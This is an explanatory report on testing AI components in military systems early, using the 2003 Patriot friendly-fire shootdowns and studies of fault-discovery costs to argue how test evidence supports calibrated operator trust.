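# Early testing of AI in defence systems and how its evidence supports calibrated trust

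## Background: how defence systems are tested and what calibrated trust means

Test and evaluation is the part of military procurement that establishes whether a system works. Testers collect data on how a weapon, a vehicle or a piece of software behaves, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. Increasingly, these systems contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Examples are the image detector in a surveillance camera and the control policy that flies a drone. A complete system containing an AI component is called an AI-enabled system.

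Armed forces have usually tested systems hardest near the end of development. Many test organisations now want to test AI components from the start, because faults are easier to correct while the design can still change. Early testing also produces evidence that officials need when deciding whether to release a system, and that operators later need when deciding, perhaps in seconds, whether to act on its output. Ideally, operators rely on the system where it is reliable and nowhere else, which researchers call calibrated trust.

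### The test stages and the decisions they serve

A contractor develops the system for a programme office, the military team that manages the purchase and writes the master test plan. In developmental testing, which takes place alongside this work, contractors and government testers test components, then subsystems, then the whole integrated system, to find faults and check whether it meets the contract. The results inform the decision to begin initial production or deployment.

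Operational testing assesses whether the people who will use a system can accomplish a mission with it. Government testers run it with typical users, in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange, and traditionally on the first small production batch. The results inform the decision to begin full-rate production or deployment. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also lists live-fire testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). GAO says government testers use it to measure how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are.

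The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how aircraft are traditionally tested. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. An aircraft that passes both can be fielded, meaning released to military units for real use. The service declares initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the aircraft effectively. Full operational capability may follow several years later, when the aircraft can perform all its intended missions. Testing traditionally ends at that point.

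The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) splits oversight of these stages between two offices. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing independently of the programmes, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of major programmes.

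DOT&E has become much weaker. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to drop all functions not required by law and to cut civilian staff. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported GAO's finding that the cuts let weapons reach units with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The Pentagon, which defended the cuts to the office as a saving, has also stopped publishing weapons testing reports, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. With weaker checks at the end of testing, more depends on what testers find earlier.

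### Shift left, and testing after fielding

To "shift left" is to move test activities earlier in development, because engineers draw the timeline from left to right. Testers used to receive a more or less finished design. Under this approach, they help to shape the requirements and the buying strategy, and they test rough versions repeatedly as the design changes. A 2023 Pentagon white paper, *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, proposes starting this work as soon as planners identify a mission need. Operational testing would continue, but there could be less of it because developmental and operational testers would share data and build on each other's results.

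So far the continuum is mostly an aspiration. GAO found in December 2025 that it appeared in no Pentagon policy and that programmes had not adopted it. The rules for the two purchasing routes that absorb most of the money for weapons largely omitted early tester involvement and repeated testing, and GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programmes it examined used these practices. Habit is part of the problem. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had historically held back their findings until the final report was signed, which delayed repairs. As of March 2026, GAO still listed its first recommendation as open, although the Pentagon planned to revise the policies.

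With AI, testing also continues after a system is fielded. The National Academies treat it as certain that a fielded model will meet conditions absent from its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives this kind of change, called distribution shift, as one reason why a strong benchmark score may not carry over to deployment. The remedy is a repeated cycle in which operators' equipment records the sensor data from when the model went wrong, developers retrain the model on those data, and testers check the new version under both the old and new conditions before it is released.

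Commercial tools for this cycle often assume a fast, constant data link, which a forward unit in a war may not have. The aircraft or vehicle also needs equipment that records data in a suitable format, and the requirements have to include it years beforehand. Good testing after fielding therefore depends on involving testers early.

### What makes an AI component different for a tester

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI built from hand-written rules, such as expert systems, as "just software", to which standard test methods apply. Machine learning is harder to test. Developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it has learned a procedure of its own. An image model may hold hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, which generally have no plain meaning, so no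 one can trace a fault to a particular line as a programmer can in ordinary code.

Training images can affect a detector's performance more than its software design does, so a tester who knows only the design knows little about how well the detector will work. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) at the German Aerospace Center trained detectors to find small drones in heat images. They scored them by average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding targets and penalises false detections. Seven versions of the software, differing in design and size but all trained on the same images, scored between 0.648 and 0.759. When the researchers kept one version and changed only its training images, its score on the same test ranged from 0.131 to 0.747.

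Learned behaviour can also be brittle, meaning that a very small change of input sometimes alters the output sharply. Testers may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure, because a second flight past the same vehicle never yields exactly the same pixels. Brittleness also makes it harder to infer performance between test points. Testers of an aircraft measure it at selected speeds and altitudes and infer its behaviour in between. This is sound because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and physical theory helps testers anticipate where it does not, as near the speed of sound. For most learned models no comparable theory exists. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that regions of bad performance can lie scattered between the test points, so that standard statistical designs make a model look more predictable than it is. It advises testers to characterise average and worst-case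 performance separately, and to search deliberately for the worst cases.

AI components also change quickly. Each retraining may remove old faults and introduce new ones, and some models continue to learn in use. A test result therefore applies to a particular version under particular conditions, and testers must check again how much of it carries over to the next version.

### How parts that work alone fail together

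Integration risk is the risk that parts which work alone will fail when combined with each other, with sensors or with operators. Much of this risk comes from information that one team never gave another. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) interviewed 20 practitioners for *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* and collected 140 cases in which a wrong assumption about some part of a system had caused trouble. Information about the trained model made up the largest share of what was missing, at 36 per cent. One software engineer could never get the data scientists to provide a description of the components or a reasonable test to run on them. The interviewees were the researchers' own contacts, and the study left out any problem that better communication would not have solved, so its percentages show what kinds of mismatch occur but are weak evidence of how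 often projects fail.

The most familiar mechanism is a sensor that differs from the one that recorded the training data. Lenhard and colleagues had recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on the first camera scored 0.459, while one trained on the second scored 0.690. On the first camera's images, the detector trained on the second camera did almost as well as the one trained on the first (0.614 against 0.625). An engineer could not have predicted from the data sheets which direction would show the larger loss. The cameras also differed in viewpoint and field of view, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the sensor.

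In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) simulated a car with identical cameras mounted in two layouts, one 50 centimetres lower than the other and with the cameras somewhat closer together. Six detectors trained on one layout lost an average of 19.6 percentage points of precision when tested on the other. The most robust design lost about 7 points and the least robust lost 37.

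Timing errors can occur even when each component meets its specification. Export-restricted thermal cameras often deliver fewer than nine images a second, while ordinary video runs at 25, so recording equipment repeats frames to make up the difference. This would hardly affect a detector that processes one image at a time. But a tracker that calculates speed from the change between successive frames would compute zero for each repeated frame, then almost three times the true speed when a new one arrives. Mismatched units cause similar trouble, since a route planner that expects metres can accept an altitude in feet as valid.

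A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and the next component acts on detections that score above a cut-off. This treats the score as a probability with a fixed meaning, which can be a mistake. Lenhard and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.25 to a larger and a smaller version of one detector, both trained on the same images. About 37 per cent of the smaller version's detections were false, compared with 3 per cent of the larger version's, although the smaller version missed fewer drones. An engineer who switched to the smaller version to save computing power, and kept the same cut-off, would send the next component many more false alarms.

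Feedback between components is harder to catch because it occurs only when the whole system runs. In the German tests, the detector sometimes marked a passing aircraft as a drone and missed the real drone in the same image. On a recording, that is an error in one frame. But if the detector steered the camera, the camera would follow the aircraft, the drone would leave the picture, and the detector could no longer find it. Tests on recorded images cannot expose this feedback because the detector's output does not change what the recording shows.

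The last interface is the one between the system and its operator. A designer may intend a drone detector to prompt the operator to look wherever a box appears on the screen, but a tired operator may come to assume that an empty screen means there are no drones. Even the best detectors in the German study missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. That is tolerable if the detector is only a prompt, but disastrous if operators rely on it to rule drones out. Component tests would not catch this failure, because no component has malfunctioned.

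### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Whether an operator misuses a system in this way depends partly on trust, a word that people in the field use loosely. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives what has become the standard account. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of letting the machine do the job. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to engage it, and workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. Researchers therefore have to measure trust and reliance separately, and they have proposed more than 60 measures for trust in AI and autonomous systems alone.

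Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, namely how well it actually performs its task within stated conditions. In *Developing AI Trust*, written for military testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) stress that trustworthiness varies with the goal, the environment and the level of risk.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and it leads people to rely on automation when they should not. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of what the system can do. It leads people to forgo help they could have had, like the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

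Lee and See also ask for specificity, meaning that trust should differ between a system's functions and change with its situation. In one test, for example, the drone detector missed 54 per cent of drones overall, but 12 per cent over water, 22 per cent against open sky and 68 per cent in urban scenes. An operator who was given only the overall figure, and matched their trust to it, would trust the detector too little over water and too much in urban scenes.

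More trust is therefore not always better. Razin and Alexander observe that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, and they want testers to assess both trust and trustworthiness so that the two can be matched. They add that different people need different evidence. An official who decides whether to field a system may ask for an assurance case, a structured argument that connects claims about the system to the evidence for them. An operator mainly needs to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work.

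That knowledge goes out of date. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, describe trust and trustworthiness as both changing over time, as users, systems and their interactions develop. For example, an operator may spend months learning where a detector fails, and then retraining changes where it fails.

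## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: faults found in combat

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews trusted the Patriot air and missile defence system's classifications in conditions where these were much less reliable than the crews believed. Within eleven days, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the same period, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

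Patriot's computer sorted radar tracks into aircraft and types of missile using rules written by engineers, not machine learning. Writers on military AI still use the case because the operator's position is much the same. A machine classifies an object, and a person has perhaps a minute to accept or reject the result. The AI Incident Database lists the F/A-18 shootdown as *Incident 445*. When friendly fire brought down three US F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) cited both of the 2003 losses, although nobody had yet established the cause of the new incident. The comparison is limited because investigators could read Patriot's rules and identify one that was too broad, which they could not do with a learned model.

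### How Patriot came to fire automatically

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the Army came to use the second mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they were unreliable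 in unusual or ambiguous situations.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control. The Army was pleased with the results, and Hawley says its complacency afterwards led to "unwarranted trust in, and reliance on" the automatic mode. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

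### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of the morning and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile. The descending Tornado fitted the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

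This was a component fault, and an early test could have found it. Long before the whole system was ready, testers could have fed the classification software radar tracks of friendly aircraft coming in to land and counted how many met the criteria for a missile.

The computer also took into account whether the aircraft identified itself through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and equipment on the aircraft replies automatically. The battery's interrogator for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working but got no reply from the Tornado. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit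 warning. This was also a component fault, and engineers could have found it on a bench by cutting each power supply in turn and checking for the warning.

All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes. If the power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's IFF, the codes would not have helped, but the board still judged that their absence made the accident more likely. Without the equipment, the crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft without working IFF. These integration faults arose during the deployment, so no test during development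 would have caught them, but a check of each battery before it went on duty could have.

The last fault was overreliance on the system. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Exercises in which the system classified some friendly aircraft as missiles could have shown beforehand whether crews ever rejected a classification.

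US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF and found that the crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the IFF as only one of eight contributory factors, which also included the rules of engagement and an approach route planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. The British account is more useful to a tester because some IFF equipment will always fail in a large air campaign. A defence that fires on a friendly aircraft whenever this happens is unsafe, even if each unit is very reliable.

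### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers that reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one. The board does not explain in its summary why the radar locked on, so the incident is weak evidence about any particular component.

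Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* recounts that pilots caught by a Patriot radar had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and radio a control aircraft to have the lock broken. This is evidence of poor integration between the Army and the air forces. Joint exercises with real batteries and aircraft could have exposed the problem, but tests of Patriot alone could not.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

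After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The system could still classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Soon after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, left the battery before the shootdown, so his account in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies on unnamed sources. They told him that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile and that it was predicted to hit the position of one of them, Echo Battery. An officer at the battalion command post ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. Hawley says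 the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire at once.

According to Hawley, the supposed ballistic missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile, and homed in on the F/A-18. The physicist Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how such tracks could arise when batteries are close together.

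A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to travel out and back. If a second radar of the same type illuminates the same aircraft, the first may receive the second's reflected pulse and treat it as its own. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds corresponds to 30 kilometres at the speed of light. The radar halves this to account for a return journey, so it places a "ghost" roughly 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, on the same line of sight and therefore higher. For some aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. This explanation is a guess, as the paper's title states, but it fits what soldiers told Riggs about never having seen such ghosts before they deployed to Kuwait.

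If this explanation is right, the fault lay in how several radars were integrated, and testing one battery by itself would never have revealed it. Testers would have needed at least two batteries tracking the same aircraft, or a simulation of them. The Army's preparation was limited. Douglas (2003), in the Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, reports that units worked out how to combine with other Patriot battalions "on the fly". *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the newest interceptor, PAC-3, had been through only four operational tests. Two of the seven PAC-3s in those tests destroyed their targets, but a hit count does not measure how often a system fires at its own side.

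The change to standby was a fault in the interface between crew and machine. Commanders improvised it within days, so testing before the war could not have covered it. But a single rehearsal with the launchers disconnected would have shown that an order to go to "ready" would now cause the system to fire.

The crews' reliance on their systems made matters worse. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that two batteries and the command post grew "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. If interference between radars produced the track, however, those reports had a common cause, and their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile. A crew could check the target's speed by pressing one tab on the display, but Riggs's sources said that the missiles launched before Echo could do so. About 100 miles to the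 south, Alpha Battery was ordered to fire on the other F/A-18, which its display also showed as a missile. Alpha had more time, examined the flight data and held its fire.

The day after the shootdown, Echo's display showed 15 missiles at once. Its officers, who no longer trusted the system, did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, so this was the right choice, but the same distrust could have been fatal if one of the missiles had been real.

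Accounts of the shootdown contradict each other. Central Command says operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and the command post ordered the launch. Hawley describes a ghost track and an unintended launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, while Hawley says they did what the Army had trained them to do. He also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, whereas Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both of those statements could be true, since commanders need not follow a board's recommendation. The other disagreements may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

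### What the Army knew before the war

Some of these faults were already known. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", which it said was no surprise because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Crews had also seen false tracks before the invasion. Both Riggs and the Army information paper report that a battery in Jordan saw them, but the Army did not pass this on to units in Kuwait. In Kuwait, Riggs watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports on the problem for higher command, but Riggs saw no change in the rules for opening fire.

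Hawley had warned about the crews' trust in 1992, in an unpublished paper on automation in air defence. He says he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training, and that later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. After the war, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything". This account of Hawley's foresight is his own, but the Defense Science Board independently confirms the central point, that the Army trained operators to trust the software. Hawley also concedes that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often, which makes such warnings easy to put off.

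In all these cases, somebody had the evidence in time, but the Army did not act on it. Earlier tests would not have helped unless someone had the authority and the will to correct the faults.

### Whether more operator control is the remedy

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused any damage. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements in the same war. Two losses in about 41,000 coalition sorties is a very low error rate, but a crew looking at a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, and that depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky. With 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, a system that misclassified only one sortie in 4,500 would produce as many false missile symbols as real ones.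 Crews had learned a level of trust suited to heavy missile attacks, not to a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The board's remedy was to give operators more involvement and control through new software, displays and training. Hawley accepts that heavy missile attacks require automation, but he doubts that a person supervising it is much of a safeguard. People are poor at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then taking over within a minute. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He wants crews to build trust through experience of hard cases, so that they learn when to check the system.

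He also blames the Pentagon's fixed sequence from requirements to late testing and fielding, which he calls an "irreversible waterfall". He proposes repeated trials with expert users as soon as prototypes exist, though he admits that specialists like him give better advice once there is a prototype than before. After 2003, the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

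## Studies of when faults are found and what late discovery costs

In the Patriot cases, people died because faults were found late. Officials more often argue for early testing on the grounds that faults cost less to fix early than late. Engineers have repeated this claim for about fifty years, often with a precise multiplier for how much more a late fix costs. The evidence is good for some kinds of fault and poor for others, and the multipliers are unreliable.

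### Boehm's curve

The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that errors cost more to fix at later stages of a project, and he set out the finding at length in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He combined figures from large 1970s projects at IBM, Bell Labs, GTE and TRW, and plotted the relative cost of fixing an error against the stage at which engineers fixed it. In one chart, an error in the requirements cost about 40 times as much to fix in acceptance testing, when users try the finished product, as it did while the requirements were still on paper. In another, the cost rose about 100-fold before delivery on large projects and less steeply on small ones.

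Later work builds on earlier work, so changing one sentence of a requirement may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

The data are harder to check. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the claim through the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. The original studies did not publish their data points, and in two of them it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. A 2004 NASA report listed nine sources for the effect, but according to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's book rested on data from real projects, and four of the others were invented examples. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM have since reported that fixing a defect after delivery costs 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early in large projects, but outsiders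 cannot check those ratios either, because the companies did not provide the raw data.

### The aerospace estimates

Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin and other members of a research cooperative, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), made a similar argument for aircraft. Their programme, System Architecture Virtual Integration (SAVI), aims to join computer models of an aircraft's parts before anyone builds the parts. *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Hansson and colleagues, 2009) stated that 70 per cent of faults enter early in development, while 80 per cent are not found until integration testing or later, when they cost at least 16 times as much to repair. AVSI (2012) gave a breakdown by stage.

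| Stage | Share of faults introduced (%) | Share of faults found (%) | Estimated relative cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, system design, software architecture | 70 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Component design, coding, unit testing | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Integration testing | 10 | 50.5 | 16 |
| System testing | 0 | 9 | 40 |
| Acceptance testing | – | 20.5 | 110 |

The last three rows of the "found" column add up to the 80 per cent. *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013) divides the 70 per cent equally between requirements and architecture. It also cites a NASA study in which a third of requirements errors were requirements that nobody had written down. Testers who check a system against its written requirements will tend to miss these until the parts are integrated or people start using the system.

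The SAVI team took its percentages from earlier publications, not from a count of faults in aircraft. The 2009 report cites a 2002 study of the economics of software testing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a 2004 textbook on software quality, and Boehm's 1981 book, so SAVI's figures partly repeat Boehm's evidence. The 2013 paper puts the cost of late correction as high as 300 to 1,000 times the cost of prompt correction, whereas SAVI's website gives 16 to 100 times. These figures support the claim that many faults surface at integration, but they don't justify using a particular multiplier in a budget.

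SAVI tested whether its remedy was feasible. Over two months, engineers in the United States, France and Britain built a shared model of an aircraft and its computers. They found that software could compare the suppliers' specifications and detect mismatched units or data formats before the components were built. The same kinds of mismatch cause problems when an AI component is added to a larger system.

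*ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* (Hansson, Helton and Feiler, 2020) forecasts that virtual integration would save $2.391 billion, or 26.1 per cent, of the $9.176 billion cost of an aircraft system with 27 million lines of code. The saving would come from finding requirements errors sooner, which would reduce rework. Its size therefore depends on how much more rework costs when errors are found late, which is disputed.

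### What 171 software projects recorded

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on newer and much better data from 171 commercial software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, in fields such as banking, medical devices, aviation and engineering design. The developers logged their working time to the minute, leaving out interruptions. For each defect, they recorded the stages at which it was introduced and removed.

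The researchers estimated the time taken to fix a defect by dividing the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. The result includes the time to notice a defect, repair it and check the repair. It also includes a share of the overhead of running a test, which if anything exaggerates the extra time that late discovery adds.

The researchers still found no general rise in the time needed to fix errors found later. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The median coding error took 10 minutes in a code review and 16 in acceptance testing. The pattern was much the same for errors that took longer to fix. At the 90th percentile, a requirements error took 42 minutes in a requirements review and 126 in system testing. The only increase that passed the researchers'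 statistical tests was for errors made in planning, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in a requirements review.

Fix times varied widely, though. For requirements errors not found until system testing, the median was 24 minutes, but the middle half of the times spanned 108 minutes. With that much variation, the statistical tests could have missed a real twofold or threefold rise in fix time, but not a 40-fold or 100-fold one. Median fix times for both requirements and design errors were longest in integration testing. This may be chance, but it is what one would expect if faults between components are harder to trace than faults within them.

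### Why both findings can be true

The projects in the two bodies of evidence differ greatly in size. Half of Menzies's projects had six people or fewer and lasted about two months or less. Among those that reported their size, the median was about 4,200 lines of code and the largest was under 90,000, while the aircraft in SAVI's forecast has 27 million lines. A small team can usually remember why it made a decision, and can change it without asking a supplier in another country.

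All 171 projects also used the Team Software Process, a method developed by the employer of two of the researchers. Before any testing, developers review their own work against a checklist of their usual mistakes, and colleagues then inspect it. These teams were already finding faults early, removing 44 per cent of defects before coding, so their flat cost curve is weak evidence that other teams can safely put off looking for faults.

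One defence project fits this reading. Menzies and colleagues cite an earlier study of a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, which found that the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm himself attributed this to the developers addressing architectural risks early.

A few defects can also be very expensive to fix even when the typical one is cheap. *The ROI of Systems Engineering* reports, from an analysis of project records, that 20 per cent of defects accounted for 80 per cent of rework costs, and that most of these expensive defects came from poorly defined architecture and unresolved risks. Such defects have little effect on the median cost of a fix, but they can determine whether a programme stays within budget.

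Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest that in an aircraft carrier, a bad early decision about the basic design may be too expensive to reverse, while the software for the lifts or the radar displays can change often if its interfaces are well defined. They do not claim that their result applies to defence, and their data cover only working time up to delivery. A weapons programme that finds a fault late may have to pay for another flight test, a replacement part on every vehicle already built, and months of contractor staff time spent waiting for both.

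### Late discovery in US defence programmes

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, used to publish evidence on how often operational testers found problems that developmental testers should have found first. It began counting these cases after members of Congress complained about them in 2011. *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014) reports that 44 programmes had significant problems in initial operational testing in 2013. In a dozen of them, testers discovered new problems that should have been found and fixed earlier. Those programmes included an Army communications network, an air-to-air missile and a torpedo.

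The next year's count, in DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, is more detailed. Of 48 programmes that went through operational testing in fiscal year 2014, 15 had no significant problems. Eight had only new problems, 15 had only problems that were already known, and ten had both. Leaving cybersecurity aside, testers recorded 69 significant problems:

- 42 were already known before the test began.
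- 16 were new, and earlier testing could have found them.
- 11 were new, and only the realistic conditions of operational testing could have exposed them.

Earlier testing could thus have caught fewer than a quarter of these problems. Most of the rest were already on record and needed repair, as with the faults in Patriot's identification equipment before 2003. Of nine programmes that entered initial or follow-on operational testing with known effectiveness problems, five had not identified a fix. Only operational testing could expose 11 of the problems, which is a reason to keep a realistic test near the end, however good the early tests are. It is also a reason to involve typical users sooner, because early operational tests, held before the formal initial one, revealed more new problems per programme than initial or follow-on tests did.

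DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) examined 115 programmes that had slipped by six months or more. In 87 of them, a performance problem discovered in testing contributed to the delay. Funding, scheduling or management contributed in 72, and manufacturing, software development or integration in 61. Difficulties in running the tests, such as a missing target or ship, contributed in only 26 and were never the sole cause. Patriot's PAC-3 had the longest delay, at least 15 years. Operational testers found in 2002 that it did not meet all its key requirements, and the Army continued to buy missiles in two-year batches without a decision to begin full-rate production.

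The office wanted to rebut the complaint that testing holds programmes up, and its evidence on that point is good. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) likewise found that oversight of operational testing had added little to cost or schedule. The delay study is much weaker support for testing early. It left out programmes that ran on time, so it can't compare them with the delayed ones. Problems found in developmental testing also contributed to delays in more programmes (70) than problems found in operational testing (49), so faults found at the earlier stage still contributed to delays.

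GAO suspects that a deeper cause is the unrealistic business case on which programmes often win approval. It includes optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in tests. When the tests go badly, costs rise, schedules slip and programme officials blame the testing. GAO calls testing in such cases the "canary in the coal mine". An earlier test would expose a bad plan sooner, but it would save money only if officials were then willing to change or abandon the plan. Gilmore, a former director of DOT&E, wrote that the Army had spent more than a billion dollars a year since 1996 on programmes it later cancelled, not counting its largest failure, the Future Combat System. He argued that earlier and more thorough testing might have revealed the problems while they were cheaper to fix, or let officials cancel sooner.

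### What AI changes

None of these studies measured what it costs to fix a military AI component early or late. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on testing military AI from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), states that errors are cheapest to correct early in development but gives no data. For now, the economic case for testing AI early rests on reasoning about which changes are cheap.

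Retraining can be cheap if developers already have suitable examples, because they can correct a model without modifying the vehicle that carries it, much as a small software team corrects its code. Retesting afterwards may take much longer than the retraining.

The cost of fixing a fault late rises quickly when the necessary training examples do not exist. The German drone detector did badly in urban scenes. In a military programme, if testers noticed such a weakness while the developers were still recording images, the developers could add some city flights to the schedule. After fielding, they would have to organise a new campaign, with drones, cameras, permission to fly and people to label the images. Retraining would cost about the same in both cases.

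Data rights can also be expensive to obtain late. If a contractor owns the training images or the model, and the original contract did not give the government access, officials have to negotiate for it with a supplier that knows they cannot get it elsewhere. CNAS recommends that contracts require developers to share information about their design techniques, partly so that testers and users know about any "hidden AI" in a system.

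If the camera cannot resolve a small drone at the required distance, retraining will not help, and the programme must replace the camera on every vehicle. It may also need training images from the new camera. Changing how operators use the system can cost as much. If a unit wants to use a drone detector to confirm that no drones are present, and not just as a prompt to look, the service may need a different display, new procedures, new training for crews and another round of tests.

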